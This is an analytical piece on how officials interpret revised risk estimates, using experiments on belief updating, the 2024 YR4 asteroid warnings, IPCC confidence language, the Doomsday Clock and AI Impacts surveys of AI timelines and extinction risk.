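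If officials respond more to lower estimates than to higher ones, their beliefs could end up too low when AI risk estimates go up and down. For example, an official might move 60% of the way towards a lower estimate but only 40% of the way towards a higher one. If a source alternated between 10% and 20%, its estimates would average 15%, but the official's belief would end up swinging between about 12% and 15%, with an average below 14%. That average would stay too low for as long as the revisions continued, even though the forecasts had no trend.

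It isn't obvious which AI revisions officials would take as good news, though. A longer timeline may please a minister who worries about safety and disappoint one who has promised an AI-driven economic boom.

### Ranges, sample sizes and certainty

How far a new result should move someone depends on how uncertain the person is and how uncertain the result is. In the standard model that both updating studies use, the right weight on the new result is:

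weight = (own uncertainty)² / [(own uncertainty)² + (uncertainty of the result)²]

Uncertainty here means a standard deviation. If the result and the person's prior belief are equally uncertain, the result gets a weight of one half. If the result is twice as uncertain as the belief, its weight drops to 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth.

People in Vivalt and Coville's experiment didn't seem to separate precise and imprecise results this sharply. The direct evidence for this is weak, since only one of three versions of the test was statistically significant. The researchers also simulated how the measured biases would affect a typical participant who read six studies. The participant would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, though the evidence supported 4.1. Their 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

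The Brazilian officials also paid too little attention to sample size. A Colombian study had 1,420 participants, about 11 times as many as a Jamaican one with 130. If precision depended only on sample size, the weight officials gave the study relative to their own belief should have been 11 times as high for the Colombian study, but it was 1.8 times as high. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the officials, who were estimating the effect in their own municipality. Even a huge study in Colombia leaves doubt about whether the programme would work in Brazil, which reduces the advantage of a large sample.

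Officials will probably pay too much attention to small changes in the median date of an AI forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 2030 and an 80% range of 2027 to 2048, and a year later gives 2032 and 2027 to 2050. Her probability of arrival by the end of 2030 might have fallen only from 50% to 44%. Almost every date that was plausible in the first forecast is still plausible in the second, but an official who ignores the ranges will see a two-year delay and may put off a decision when the forecast gives little reason to. This prediction about officials is an inference by analogy, because the confidence interval in a study describes how precisely the researchers measured something, while the range in a forecast describes what could happen.

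The way an estimate is presented can make people respond to it more. In another part of their survey, Vivalt and Coville asked people to estimate a temperature. Adding a confidence interval to a single figure made little difference to how far people revised their estimates, but also adding the range that held the middle half of the values made them revise more. For AI dates, that would mean publishing the 25% and 75% points as well as the outer limits. The experiment shows that people gave the information more weight when they saw the extra figures, but not that they understood it better.

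A follow-up with 877 Mechanical Turk workers suggests that many people don't know what a confidence interval is. The workers said how many tokens they would pay to see results of different precision:

| Result on offer | Least precise | Most precise |
|---|---|---|
| What a person following the formula would pay | 4.9 | 39.8 |
| Paid when they saw a 95% confidence interval | 17.4 | 22.4 |
| Paid when they saw the equivalent sample size | 14.6 | 25.9 |

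They also paid more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, although the two contain identical information. Similarly, if a publisher of AI forecasts switched from 80% to 90% ranges between editions, officials might think the forecasters had become less certain, or better informed, when the underlying forecast had not changed.

Officials who are too sure of their own beliefs will make the opposite mistake and move too little. If an official ought to be as uncertain as the new result, the formula gives that result a weight of one half. If the official feels only half as uncertain as they should, the weight falls to one fifth. Friedman's results suggest that such overconfidence is common. He scored officials by squared error, where lower scores are better and answering 50% to every question scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse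 than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have useful knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled it out. About 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

Officials who said they were completely certain were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Most of the questions were about present facts. Officials were even more overconfident in the 2,546 answers that were forecasts, though those questions may have been harder. They were still overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, as 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

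Giving a new estimate too little weight and paying too little attention to its range have opposite effects on how much an official's view changes. No study shows which effect is stronger when an official reads a revised AI forecast. It probably depends on whether they already have an opinion. An official who is new to AI and has no view may take the revised date too literally, while a minister who has been saying "not in my lifetime" for years may barely change their mind.

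Friedman also found that officials tend to overestimate the chance of whatever possibility they are asked about. He asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. Officials may therefore overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if every update they receive covers only that possibility. Friedman advises intelligence agencies to assess several possible outcomes together, so a briefing could give the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 next to the chance of reaching 2040 without one.

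A lesson of about two minutes reduced the officials' overconfidence. At the start of the survey, Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials a chart of earlier groups' overconfidence, which compared their stated probabilities with how often they had been right. The officials who saw it had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't (lower is better). Their answers were also closer to 50%, at an average of 23 points away compared with 28. They would still have done better by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study didn't measure how long the improvement lasts.

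The lesson worked by showing people predictions beside outcomes. A series of AI risk estimates over time contains only predictions, so people probably wouldn't learn the same caution from it alone. Forecasters could help by adding their track record on questions whose outcomes are already known.

All of this concerns quick individual judgements, and a ministry's considered view may differ. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the analysts were not confident enough. He suggests that working in an organisation may check people's natural overconfidence, and even overcorrect it.

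### Evidence that conflicts with an official's politics

Baekgaard and colleagues chose a question that divides Danish politicians, whether public or private providers should run public services. In one experiment, councillors saw how many parents were satisfied with each of two invented schools. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the second had 47 and 9. The second school had the higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77%, but councillors had to calculate the percentages to see this. A similar experiment was about road maintenance.

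When the table labelled the providers A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no clear difference. When it labelled them public and private, 84–98% of the councillors whose views best fitted the right answer chose correctly, compared with 38–61% of those whose views conflicted with it most. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

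In a third experiment, councillors saw one, three or five rows of data on patients' recovery after injuries, and every row favoured the same provider. When the private provider did better, councillors' politics influenced their answers more with five rows than with one, although the researchers had expected more evidence to make the right answer harder to reject. The number of rows made no significant difference when the public provider did better.

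The effect in the published model is milder than politicians "doubling down", as this result has become known. The model implies that going from one row to five raised correct answers from 77% to 92% among the strongest supporters of private provision and lowered them from about 50% to 42% among the strongest supporters of public provision. About two thirds of the increase in the gap therefore came from people getting better at reading evidence they liked.

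By inference, a longer record of AI estimates may help officials who already agree with the trend it shows more than it helps their opponents. It also lets either side, or an adviser writing a briefing, pick whichever two estimates suit them. The Danish tables had only one correct reading, so the experiment may understate how much politics can affect the way officials read a series of estimates. Officials can also accept a number as accurate but dismiss it as unimportant, since Christensen and Moynihan describe politicians playing down information that doesn't suit them.

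Politics doesn't always distort how officials read evidence, however. Hjort and colleagues tested whether Brazilian officials gave more weight to studies that confirmed their existing view of the children's programme, and found that they tended to give such studies slightly less. The programme was probably less divisive than privatisation, and the officials only had to read one number. Officials may read revised AI estimates with a fairly open mind where AI regulation has not become a party issue, and in a much more partisan way where it has.

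Two members of the Danish team, Dahlmann and Petersen, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they write that few politicians could stay credible if they denied unambiguous evidence for long enough. This is their opinion, not an experimental result, and evidence about AI risk is seldom unambiguous.

Combining the evidence first also gives politicians less to pick from. Vivalt and Coville report that Nellis et al., in *Learning about Learning*, had some success in improving how aid professionals update by showing them a meta-analysis, which pools several studies, instead of the individual results. This favours giving policymakers a single current estimate, provided that it combines everything the forecaster knows. The comparison is loose, though, because old forecasts are not separate pieces of evidence.

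### From belief to action

Officials do sometimes act on evidence. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one participant's choice. People who saw larger effects for cash transfers gave them 7 percentage points more. People who saw wider confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8 points less and research about 6 points more. They may have underestimated how uncertain the results were, but they took the uncertainty into account. An official who sees a wide range on an AI forecast might similarly decide to pay for better monitoring.

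The second Brazilian experiment followed decisions for much longer. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 newly elected mayors at a conference to a 45-minute talk on studies of tax reminder letters, and 38% attended. When the researchers surveyed the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those whose mayors had not been invited were using the letters. Attending the talk raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. The average increase across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, was about 4 points.

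Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and bring in money, so approving them is much easier than restricting a powerful industry. The mayors may also have responded to hearing about the letters, regardless of the evidence that they work. Still, one talk affected both their beliefs and their policies, and the effects were measurable more than a year later. An official could remember a briefing on AI for as long, but the forecast behind it would be out of date by then. If a source revises its estimate every quarter, an official who hears it once and acts 15 to 24 months later will be using a number that is five to eight editions old.

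## How governments have read changing estimates of other risks

The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit Earth can change overnight, so space agencies agreed years ago whom they would tell and when. Governments have also followed two slower series for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for them since 1990, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has set its Doomsday Clock since 1947. In all three cases, real officials read the estimates and sometimes acted on them, which happens in few experiments. But nobody compared governments that saw the whole series with governments that saw only the latest value, so these cases can suggest what helps readers but can't prove it.

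### An asteroid's odds rise and collapse

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate the area where it lands. Monitoring systems at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian centre soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The table shows how NASA's estimate changed, based on the agency's announcements, collected in *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (NASA, 2025), and the official review, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025).

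| Date | Chance of impact | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | The three centres checked one another's results |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | The next day, NASA's asteroid office warned its superiors that 1% was possible |
| 28–29 January | 1.2–1.3% | NASA notified other US agencies, and the warning network notified the United Nations |
| Early February | 2.3% | No new formal warning |
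| 18 February | 3.1% | No new formal warning |
| 19 February | 1.5% | No new formal warning |
| 20 February | 0.28% | The network waited to confirm the drop |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The network gave the all-clear |

The rise looks smoother in the table than it did at the time. The estimate rose to 1.7% on 1 February and fell back to 1.4% the next day, according to The Star's *Ever-shifting odds of an asteroid strike* (2025).

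Astronomers can't say exactly where a newly found asteroid will be in eight years, so they calculate a region of possible positions. The impact probability is the share of those positions in which the asteroid hits Earth. For 2024 YR4, the region was a long, narrow strip. If such a strip were a million kilometres long and every position in it were equally likely, Earth, which is about 12,756 kilometres wide, would cover 1.3% of it. If new observations then ruled out half of the positions and Earth was in the remaining half, the probability would rise to 2.6%. It would rise to 5.1% if Earth was still in the strip after another halving, and drop to zero whenever Earth was in the half ruled out.

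In this simplified picture, each halving is equally likely to double the estimate or reduce it to zero, so the average stays at 1.3%, as the martingale property requires. The real calculation uses a bell-shaped distribution, so the fall takes a few steps instead of one. Scientific American compared the asteroid to a bullet flying towards a paper target. As the bullet gets closer, observers can narrow down where it will land, and the bull's-eye fills more of the remaining area, even if the bullet will miss.

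The estimate's collapse in February didn't show that 3.1% had been too high. If 100 asteroids each reach a correct estimate of 3%, about three will hit, and their estimates will keep rising to 100%. The estimates for the other 97 or so will fall to zero, and until they do, nobody can tell which asteroids will miss. Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre for near-Earth objects, had predicted a rise followed by a rapid fall. He said afterwards that if the asteroid had been on course to hit, "the probability would have continued to rise" (Michigan Public, 2025).

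Astronomers would need many such asteroids to check whether estimates of 3% are right on average, and there have been almost none. Borzych counts only two in the past 25 years that reached level 3 or above on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. The other was Apophis, which peaked at 2.7% in 2004. Astronomers trust these estimates because they trust the physics and measurements behind them, and AI forecasters have nothing comparable.

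### What the 1% threshold triggered

Two international groups share the work of responding to asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space agencies, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings agencies together to plan missions. In IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017), they proposed three thresholds:

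- IAWN issues a warning if an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.
- Governments start preparing on the ground if an object wider than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.
- SMPAG starts planning possible missions if an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years.

The two groups called 1% a compromise between alarming people too easily and warning them too late, and a figure that governments can understand. Their reason for 10% was that astronomers can then work out which parts of the world are at risk, so people there have something definite to prepare for.

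NASA confirmed that the estimate had passed 1% and on the evening of 28 January notified the White House science office, the emergency management agency FEMA, the Space Force and the State Department. IAWN sent its own warning to the UN the next day, its first outside an exercise, and the UN passed it to 193 member states on 30 January. Many of the American officials were new to their jobs, because the president had been inaugurated on 20 January. A NASA directive already required the notification, so they didn't have to decide whether 1.3% warranted one.

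On 4 February, an IAWN committee decided to send its next formal notice only if the impact probability passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in April. The estimate more than doubled between the first notice and 18 February but stayed below 10%, so IAWN did not send a second notice. Anyone could follow the daily figures online, but IAWN formally notified governments only when a change might affect what they should do.

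The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide, so it was unclear whether it met the 50-metre condition for mission planning. SMPAG met on 31 January, decided that it was too early to act, and planned to look again in late April or early May. Borzych notes that the planning thresholds are guidance rather than orders, and that waiting would have caused little delay while telescopes were collecting the important data. In earlier exercises, teams had started planning at a much lower level of risk, which he now considers premature.

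Governments could also have worked out how likely the estimate was to reach the next threshold. If an honest estimate is 1.3%, the chance that it will ever reach 10% is at most 13%, because a higher chance would pull the average future estimate above 1.3%. NASA went further and simulated how the estimate might change as new observations came in, and Borzych reports that these simulations helped its asteroid office advise the agency's leaders. He writes that in mid-January the simulations gave a 70% chance of passing 1%, but this figure looks wrong. It would require a starting estimate of at least 0.7%, and NASA's was still only 0.55% a week later, so he may have simplified the result.

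### How the agencies explained the rise

Before anyone found asteroid 2024 YR4, ESA wrote in *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022) that an asteroid often looks risky at first, then riskier, then suddenly safe. In early February 2025, ESA wrote that the estimate for 2024 YR4 would probably follow the same pattern, "first rising and then falling". In its official notice to governments, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), IAWN warned that the impact probability could reach "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall back below 1%.

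These warnings were about the trend effect. Davide Farnocchia, who calculates asteroid orbits at NASA, told reporters that the probability had doubled, "but that doesn't mean that it will keep doing so". Some readers extended the trend anyway. In a comment on a page of updates from ESA (2025), one reader calculated that the probability would be over 50% by 2032 if it kept growing at its recent rate. ESA also wrote on 21 February that the risk might soon reach zero "if this trend continues". ESA had better grounds than the reader, because Earth was by then at the edge of the shrinking region, but its wording encouraged people to extend trends, which its experts had been warning against.

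The agencies also avoided publishing conflicting numbers where they could. Richard Moissl, head of ESA's planetary defence office, told an IAWN meeting in October 2025 that the teams had resolved differences among themselves before posting. Their estimates still differed on the day of the peak, when NASA's was 3.1%, ESA's was 2.8% and the Italian centre's was 2.3%. All three were between the 1% and 10% thresholds, so the difference didn't affect what anyone had to do.

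Borzych calls the public communication generally a success, based on a review of press coverage and emails and interviews with 36 specialists, most of whom had worked on the response. He found that journalists kept asking why the number changed, and that most reported the answer accurately. Nobody surveyed the officials who received the notices, so we don't know how many expected the rise to continue.

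The asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon then rose and fell in the same way, but more slowly. It was 0.8% on 19 February 2025 and had reached 4.3% by June, when the asteroid was too faint to observe. It stayed there until new observations in February 2026 brought it to zero, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026). An official who checked for updates during those eight months would have learned nothing new. AI forecasts are more often like the estimate in those months than like the one in February 2025, when every clear night brought new evidence.

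### The climate panel's words and ranges

The IPCC publishes a major assessment every six or seven years, and governments approve the summary line by line. The IPCC uses a fixed scale of words for probabilities, in which "likely" means a chance of at least about two-thirds and "very likely" means at least 90%. The table gives its main wording on whether humans have caused recent warming, and the range it considers "likely" to contain the true value of climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

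| Report | Human causation | Probability | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | "likely" | 66–90% | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2007 | "very likely" | above 90% | 2–4.5 °C |
| 2013 | "extremely likely" | above 95% | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2021 | "unequivocal" | stated as fact | 2.5–4 °C |

A rational estimate of a true claim should approach 100% as the evidence improves, so the panel's wording on causation need not be a sign of campaigning, as some critics thought, just because it moved in one direction for 20 years. The claim itself also changed, which is a more serious problem for readers. In 2001 and 2007, the panel said greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since about 1950. In 2013, its headline said human influence as a whole was the dominant cause. In 2021, it called it unequivocal that humans had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, but that statement didn't include an amount.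 The panel separately gave a best estimate of 1.07 °C of human-caused warming, almost all of the warming observed. A reader who sees only the panel's four expressions of confidence may think they all refer to the same claim.

Governments on both sides of the argument used these words. President George W. Bush asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the 2001 findings. The Academy generally agreed with them, but Bush stressed in a speech that June that nobody knew how much of the warming was natural. In 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency quoted the 2007 report's "very likely" finding when it ruled that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which gave it a legal basis for regulating emissions. Three months after the 2021 report, the governments at the Glasgow climate summit stated without qualification that human activities had caused about 1.1 °C of warming.

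The definition of climate sensitivity has not changed, so its ranges are easier to compare. In 2013, the panel lowered the bottom of the range from 2 °C to 1.5 °C because newer studies of observed warming pointed to lower values. It also declined to give a best estimate, explaining in a footnote that different kinds of evidence disagreed. Although the panel was now less sure how much warming to expect, the same report raised its confidence that humans were causing the warming.

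Critics treated this as a contradiction, though the two statements answer different questions. Nic Lewis and Marcel Crok argued in *A Sensitive Matter* (2014) that the panel had played down good news about low sensitivity. A British parliamentary committee endorsed the panel's report the same year, but two members, Peter Lilley and Graham Stringer, voted against. They accepted the greenhouse effect but said that how much warming it would cause remained very uncertain. Their reaction fits experiments by Løhre and colleagues, in which people trusted a climate scientist less after she lowered the bottom of her range.

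By 2021, the panel had combined evidence from ancient climates, recorded warming and the physics of clouds, and it narrowed its "likely" range to 2.5–4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. It also gave a "very likely" range of 2–5 °C, which is as wide as the "likely" range of 2013. Someone who compared those two would wrongly conclude that the estimate had become no more precise in eight years.

The narrower range didn't settle the political argument. In 2025, the US Department of Energy published a report in which five scientists critical of the consensus argued that observations pointed to lower sensitivity than many models did. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to repeal its 2009 ruling. The agency completed the repeal in February 2026 but based it on legal arguments. Precise definitions and stated reasons helped people who wanted to know what had changed,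 but people could still choose the part of the record that suited them.

### A clock without a probability

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by researchers who had worked on the atomic bomb, addresses its annual statement to the world's leaders and citizens. Its experts set the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight when they think humanity is in more danger of destroying itself. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, after the Cold War, and at 2 minutes in 2018. The Bulletin moved it to 100 seconds in 2020, 90 in 2023, 89 in 2025 and 85 in January 2026, the closest it has ever been.

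None of these settings corresponds to a probability or a date. The move from 90 seconds to 89 can't mean the danger grew by about 1%, since the Bulletin described even a single second as a warning of extreme danger. The clock was about nuclear war for its first 60 years, but the Bulletin has since added climate change, biological threats and new technologies including AI. A reader therefore can't tell from the setting which danger has grown, or whether one has grown while another has shrunk.

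The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), dismissed the Doomsday Clock as a political stunt meant to frighten people. Others point out that it stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war. The Bulletin replies that the clock tracks lasting changes in danger and that the crisis was over before anyone could have reset it. It also compares its experts to doctors, who look at test results but use judgement to reach a diagnosis. That is a fair defence of using judgement, but a diagnosis can be checked against what happens to the patient, and there is no comparable way to check the clock.

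The Doomsday Clock is good at getting attention. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened a speech to the General Assembly on his priorities for the year by citing the clock's setting of 90 seconds to midnight. He treated it as a reason to wake up and get to work. He could hardly have used it for anything more specific, because no government has a plan for 80 seconds that differs from its plan for 90.

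### What AI forecasting lacks

The table compares the three practices with published AI forecasts on four features that seem to have helped readers.

| Feature | Asteroids | Climate panel | Doomsday Clock | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Yes | For sensitivity, but not for causation | No | Within some series |
| Preset thresholds for action | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stated reasons for each change | Yes | Yes | Yes | From some forecasters |
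| Warning of likely reversals | Yes | No | No | Rarely |

Some AI forecasters could report revisions the way the climate panel does without much difficulty. The AI Futures Project already lists its reasons for each revision, and any survey team can keep its question the same. A forecaster who changes a definition could also publish the new estimate once under the old definition, so readers can see how much of the change came from the wording.

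Warning of reversals is harder for AI forecasters than for NASA. NASA could simulate its future estimates because it knew roughly how precise the next observations would be, but AI forecasters don't know what next year's evidence will look like. They can still say in advance how much later their median date would be after a year with few advances, so that a minister is less likely to see the change as a retreat.

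The largest gap is in thresholds for action. AI companies have set some thresholds for dangerous abilities they test for, but no government is known to have decided what it will do if a published probability of AI catastrophe passes a certain level. The asteroid case suggests starting with cheap responses. When the estimated chance of impact passed 1%, the response was phone calls and telescope time, and plans for protecting people on the ground would have come only at 10%. Similarly, a low threshold for AI could trigger more testing and a briefing for ministers, with expensive restrictions reserved for a higher one.

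A probability threshold is hard to apply to AI risk because a government must decide whose estimate counts. The three asteroid centres used the same observations, and their estimates differed by less than one percentage point at the peak. AI specialists differ by tens of points, so some of their estimates would be far above a 10% threshold and others far below it. A government could name one source or panel in advance, but that would give everyone with a stake in the decision a reason to pressure the people who set the number. Outsiders who suspect tampering can recalculate an asteroid's orbit from public data, but they can't recalculate a forecast that depends on judgement. A government may therefore do better to tie its thresholds to events that anyone can check, such as an AI system passing a specified test.

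## Repeated surveys and panels on AI timelines and AI risk

A government choosing a single source of AI estimates would probably look first at the survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Since 2016, Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers nearly the same questions about timelines and risk. Newer panels, forecasting groups and websites publish more often but have shorter records. These projects show what officials could be told and how much of each apparent shift is a change in opinion, but none measured how officials interpreted the results.

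### The AI Impacts surveys

The main timeline question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to assume science continues without major disruption, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them. A separate group answers a similar question about every *occupation*.

Each person gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points and average the curves. The published 50% date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

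| | 2016 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Share of those invited | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| All tasks: 10% date | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks: 50% date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations: 10% date | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations: 50% date | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The survey gives most questions to a random subset of participants, so far fewer people answered each question than took part. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, compared with 461 and 202 in 2022. The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. Grace and her co-workers give the date as 2136 in the 2025 journal version of their paper.

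Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for machines doing all tasks moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, but this understates how much researchers' expectations shifted. The date should have moved later as six years passed without the milestone. The 2016 respondents put 40 percentage points of probability between 2025 and 2061, or about 1.1 points a year. If we spread it evenly, six years without the milestone remove nearly 7 points, and rescaling the rest moves the 50% date about three years later, to 2064. By this rough calculation, the 2022 respondents expected the milestone four years sooner than the earlier forecast implied.

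The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is much larger than the passing of one year could explain. Several checks suggest it was mostly a real change of opinion among AI researchers. The question wording was the same, and the shift was statistically significant among respondents to the version that asks for years (p = 0.0001). Recruiting from more publication venues made little difference, since the 58% of respondents from the original two venues held views very similar to those of the whole group.

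A change in where respondents studied can't explain much of the change in the average forecast either. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. Even if their share of the respondents had grown by ten percentage points, the average would have moved by only about one year.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys and are the obvious explanation for the change, though respondents weren't asked why they held their views. Individuals also weren't tracked from one survey to the next, so nobody knows whether most researchers changed their views a little or a minority changed theirs a lot.

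Shorter-term forecasts changed much less. For 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a famous artist's, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average. Researchers expected 21 of the tasks sooner than before and 11 later. For most of the tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 2023 respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had, although they expected machines to master *all* tasks sooner.

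### How much the wording matters

In every survey, some people were asked how likely AI milestones were by fixed years, and others were asked in which year the milestones would reach fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied later dates. AI Impacts gives the two versions of the question equal weight.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who chose years put the 50% date around 2040, 20 years earlier than the 2060 of the previous edition. People who chose probabilities put it around 2057, three years earlier. If the survey had used only one of these versions, the same researchers with the same opinions could have produced a headline of "20 years closer" or "three years closer" instead of "13 years closer".

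| Comparison | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|
| All tasks, 2022 and 2023 | 13 years |
| Choosing years or choosing probabilities, 2023 | 17 years |
| All occupations, 2022 and 2023 | 48 years |
| All tasks or all occupations, 2023 | 69 years |

The wording gap is bigger than the shift, but the shift can still be real if the questions stay the same. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high can still show that someone has lost two. AI Impacts has been strict about keeping its questions consistent. In the version with fixed years, most questions use horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, but the one about all tasks uses 10, 20 and 40. This began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

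The wording of the questions makes the dates themselves unreliable. Grace and her co-workers don't know which version is more accurate, and they can't fully explain why respondents put all occupations so much later than all tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Only people who get the question about tasks are told to assume that science isn't disrupted. People who get the question about occupations start by considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated, which may make full automation seem further away.

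A government that had followed forecasts about occupations instead of tasks would have seen a different pattern. Researchers' forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. The first shift may be mostly noise, because it rests on only about 100 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

Estimates of risk can be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and her co-workers cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less affected by the wording, but nobody has tested them in this way.

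### Risk estimates that did not follow the dates

If researchers expect powerful machines 13 years sooner, a minister might assume that they also think a catastrophe is more likely. Their answers to the survey's risk questions don't show this:

| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment? | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
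| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |
| If machines master every task, will the long-run result be extremely bad, such as extinction? | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |

None of the medians changed. The median for an extremely bad long-run result was 5% in all three published surveys, including the 2016 one. Medians can hide small changes when people answer in round numbers, but the first two means hardly changed either. However, only about 150 people answered each question in 2022, so the survey could have missed a change of about four percentage points. The mean for an extremely bad long-run result fell, and the share of people who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

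These answers are consistent with the new dates. The last question is conditional on the machines existing, so it doesn't matter when they arrive. The first two have no deadline, so an earlier arrival matters only to people who had doubted that the machines would ever come. Even the 100-year limit would hardly matter, because a milestone 24 or 37 years away falls well within a century.

A question with a nearer deadline could have given a different result. If we again spread the probability evenly between the published dates, the 2022 respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that machines would master every task by 2047, and the 2023 respondents gave one in two. If such machines would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from machines built by 2047 should therefore have risen from about 1.7% to 2.5%. AI Impacts didn't ask this question, but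 it is closer to what an official with a 20-year plan needs to know.

Researchers' opinions about policy didn't change in step with their forecast dates either. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority grew from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the 50% date for all tasks barely changed. The share grew by only two more points in 2023, when the date moved by 13 years.

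Critics have suspected that worried researchers are more likely to answer the survey. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives good evidence against the first suspicion. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, so campaigners probably didn't produce the result. The 5% figure could still be inaccurate, and AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

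Combining surveys from different teams can make risk estimates appear to change even when no forecaster has revised theirs. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports another team's 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, but the survey used an easier milestone than the AI Impacts surveys, which may have made the outcome seem less extreme. Someone who put the surveys in order would see 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%, and might conclude that researchers had become less worried and then more worried again.

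Estimates differ even more between types of forecaster. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people spent four months forecasting existential and catastrophic risks. According to Grace and her co-workers, superforecasters in the tournament gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. A ministry that replaced its panel of AI experts with superforecasters would see its risk estimate fall by about seven eighths.

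### What "13 years closer" leaves out

A briefing that says only "the experts moved 13 years closer" is right on the important point that AI researchers as a group quickly came to expect machines that can do every task much sooner. The two surveys used the same question, and the forecasts for occupations also moved earlier.

The sentence omits the date, so a minister could take it to mean that the machines are nearly here or that they have gone from 80 years away to 67. It also omits the 10% date, which would matter more to anyone who plans for early surprises. That date was 2027 in the 2023 survey, two years later than in the 2016 survey. Comparing calendar years is misleading here too, because the time remaining until the 10% date fell from nine years in the 2016 survey to four in the 2023 survey.

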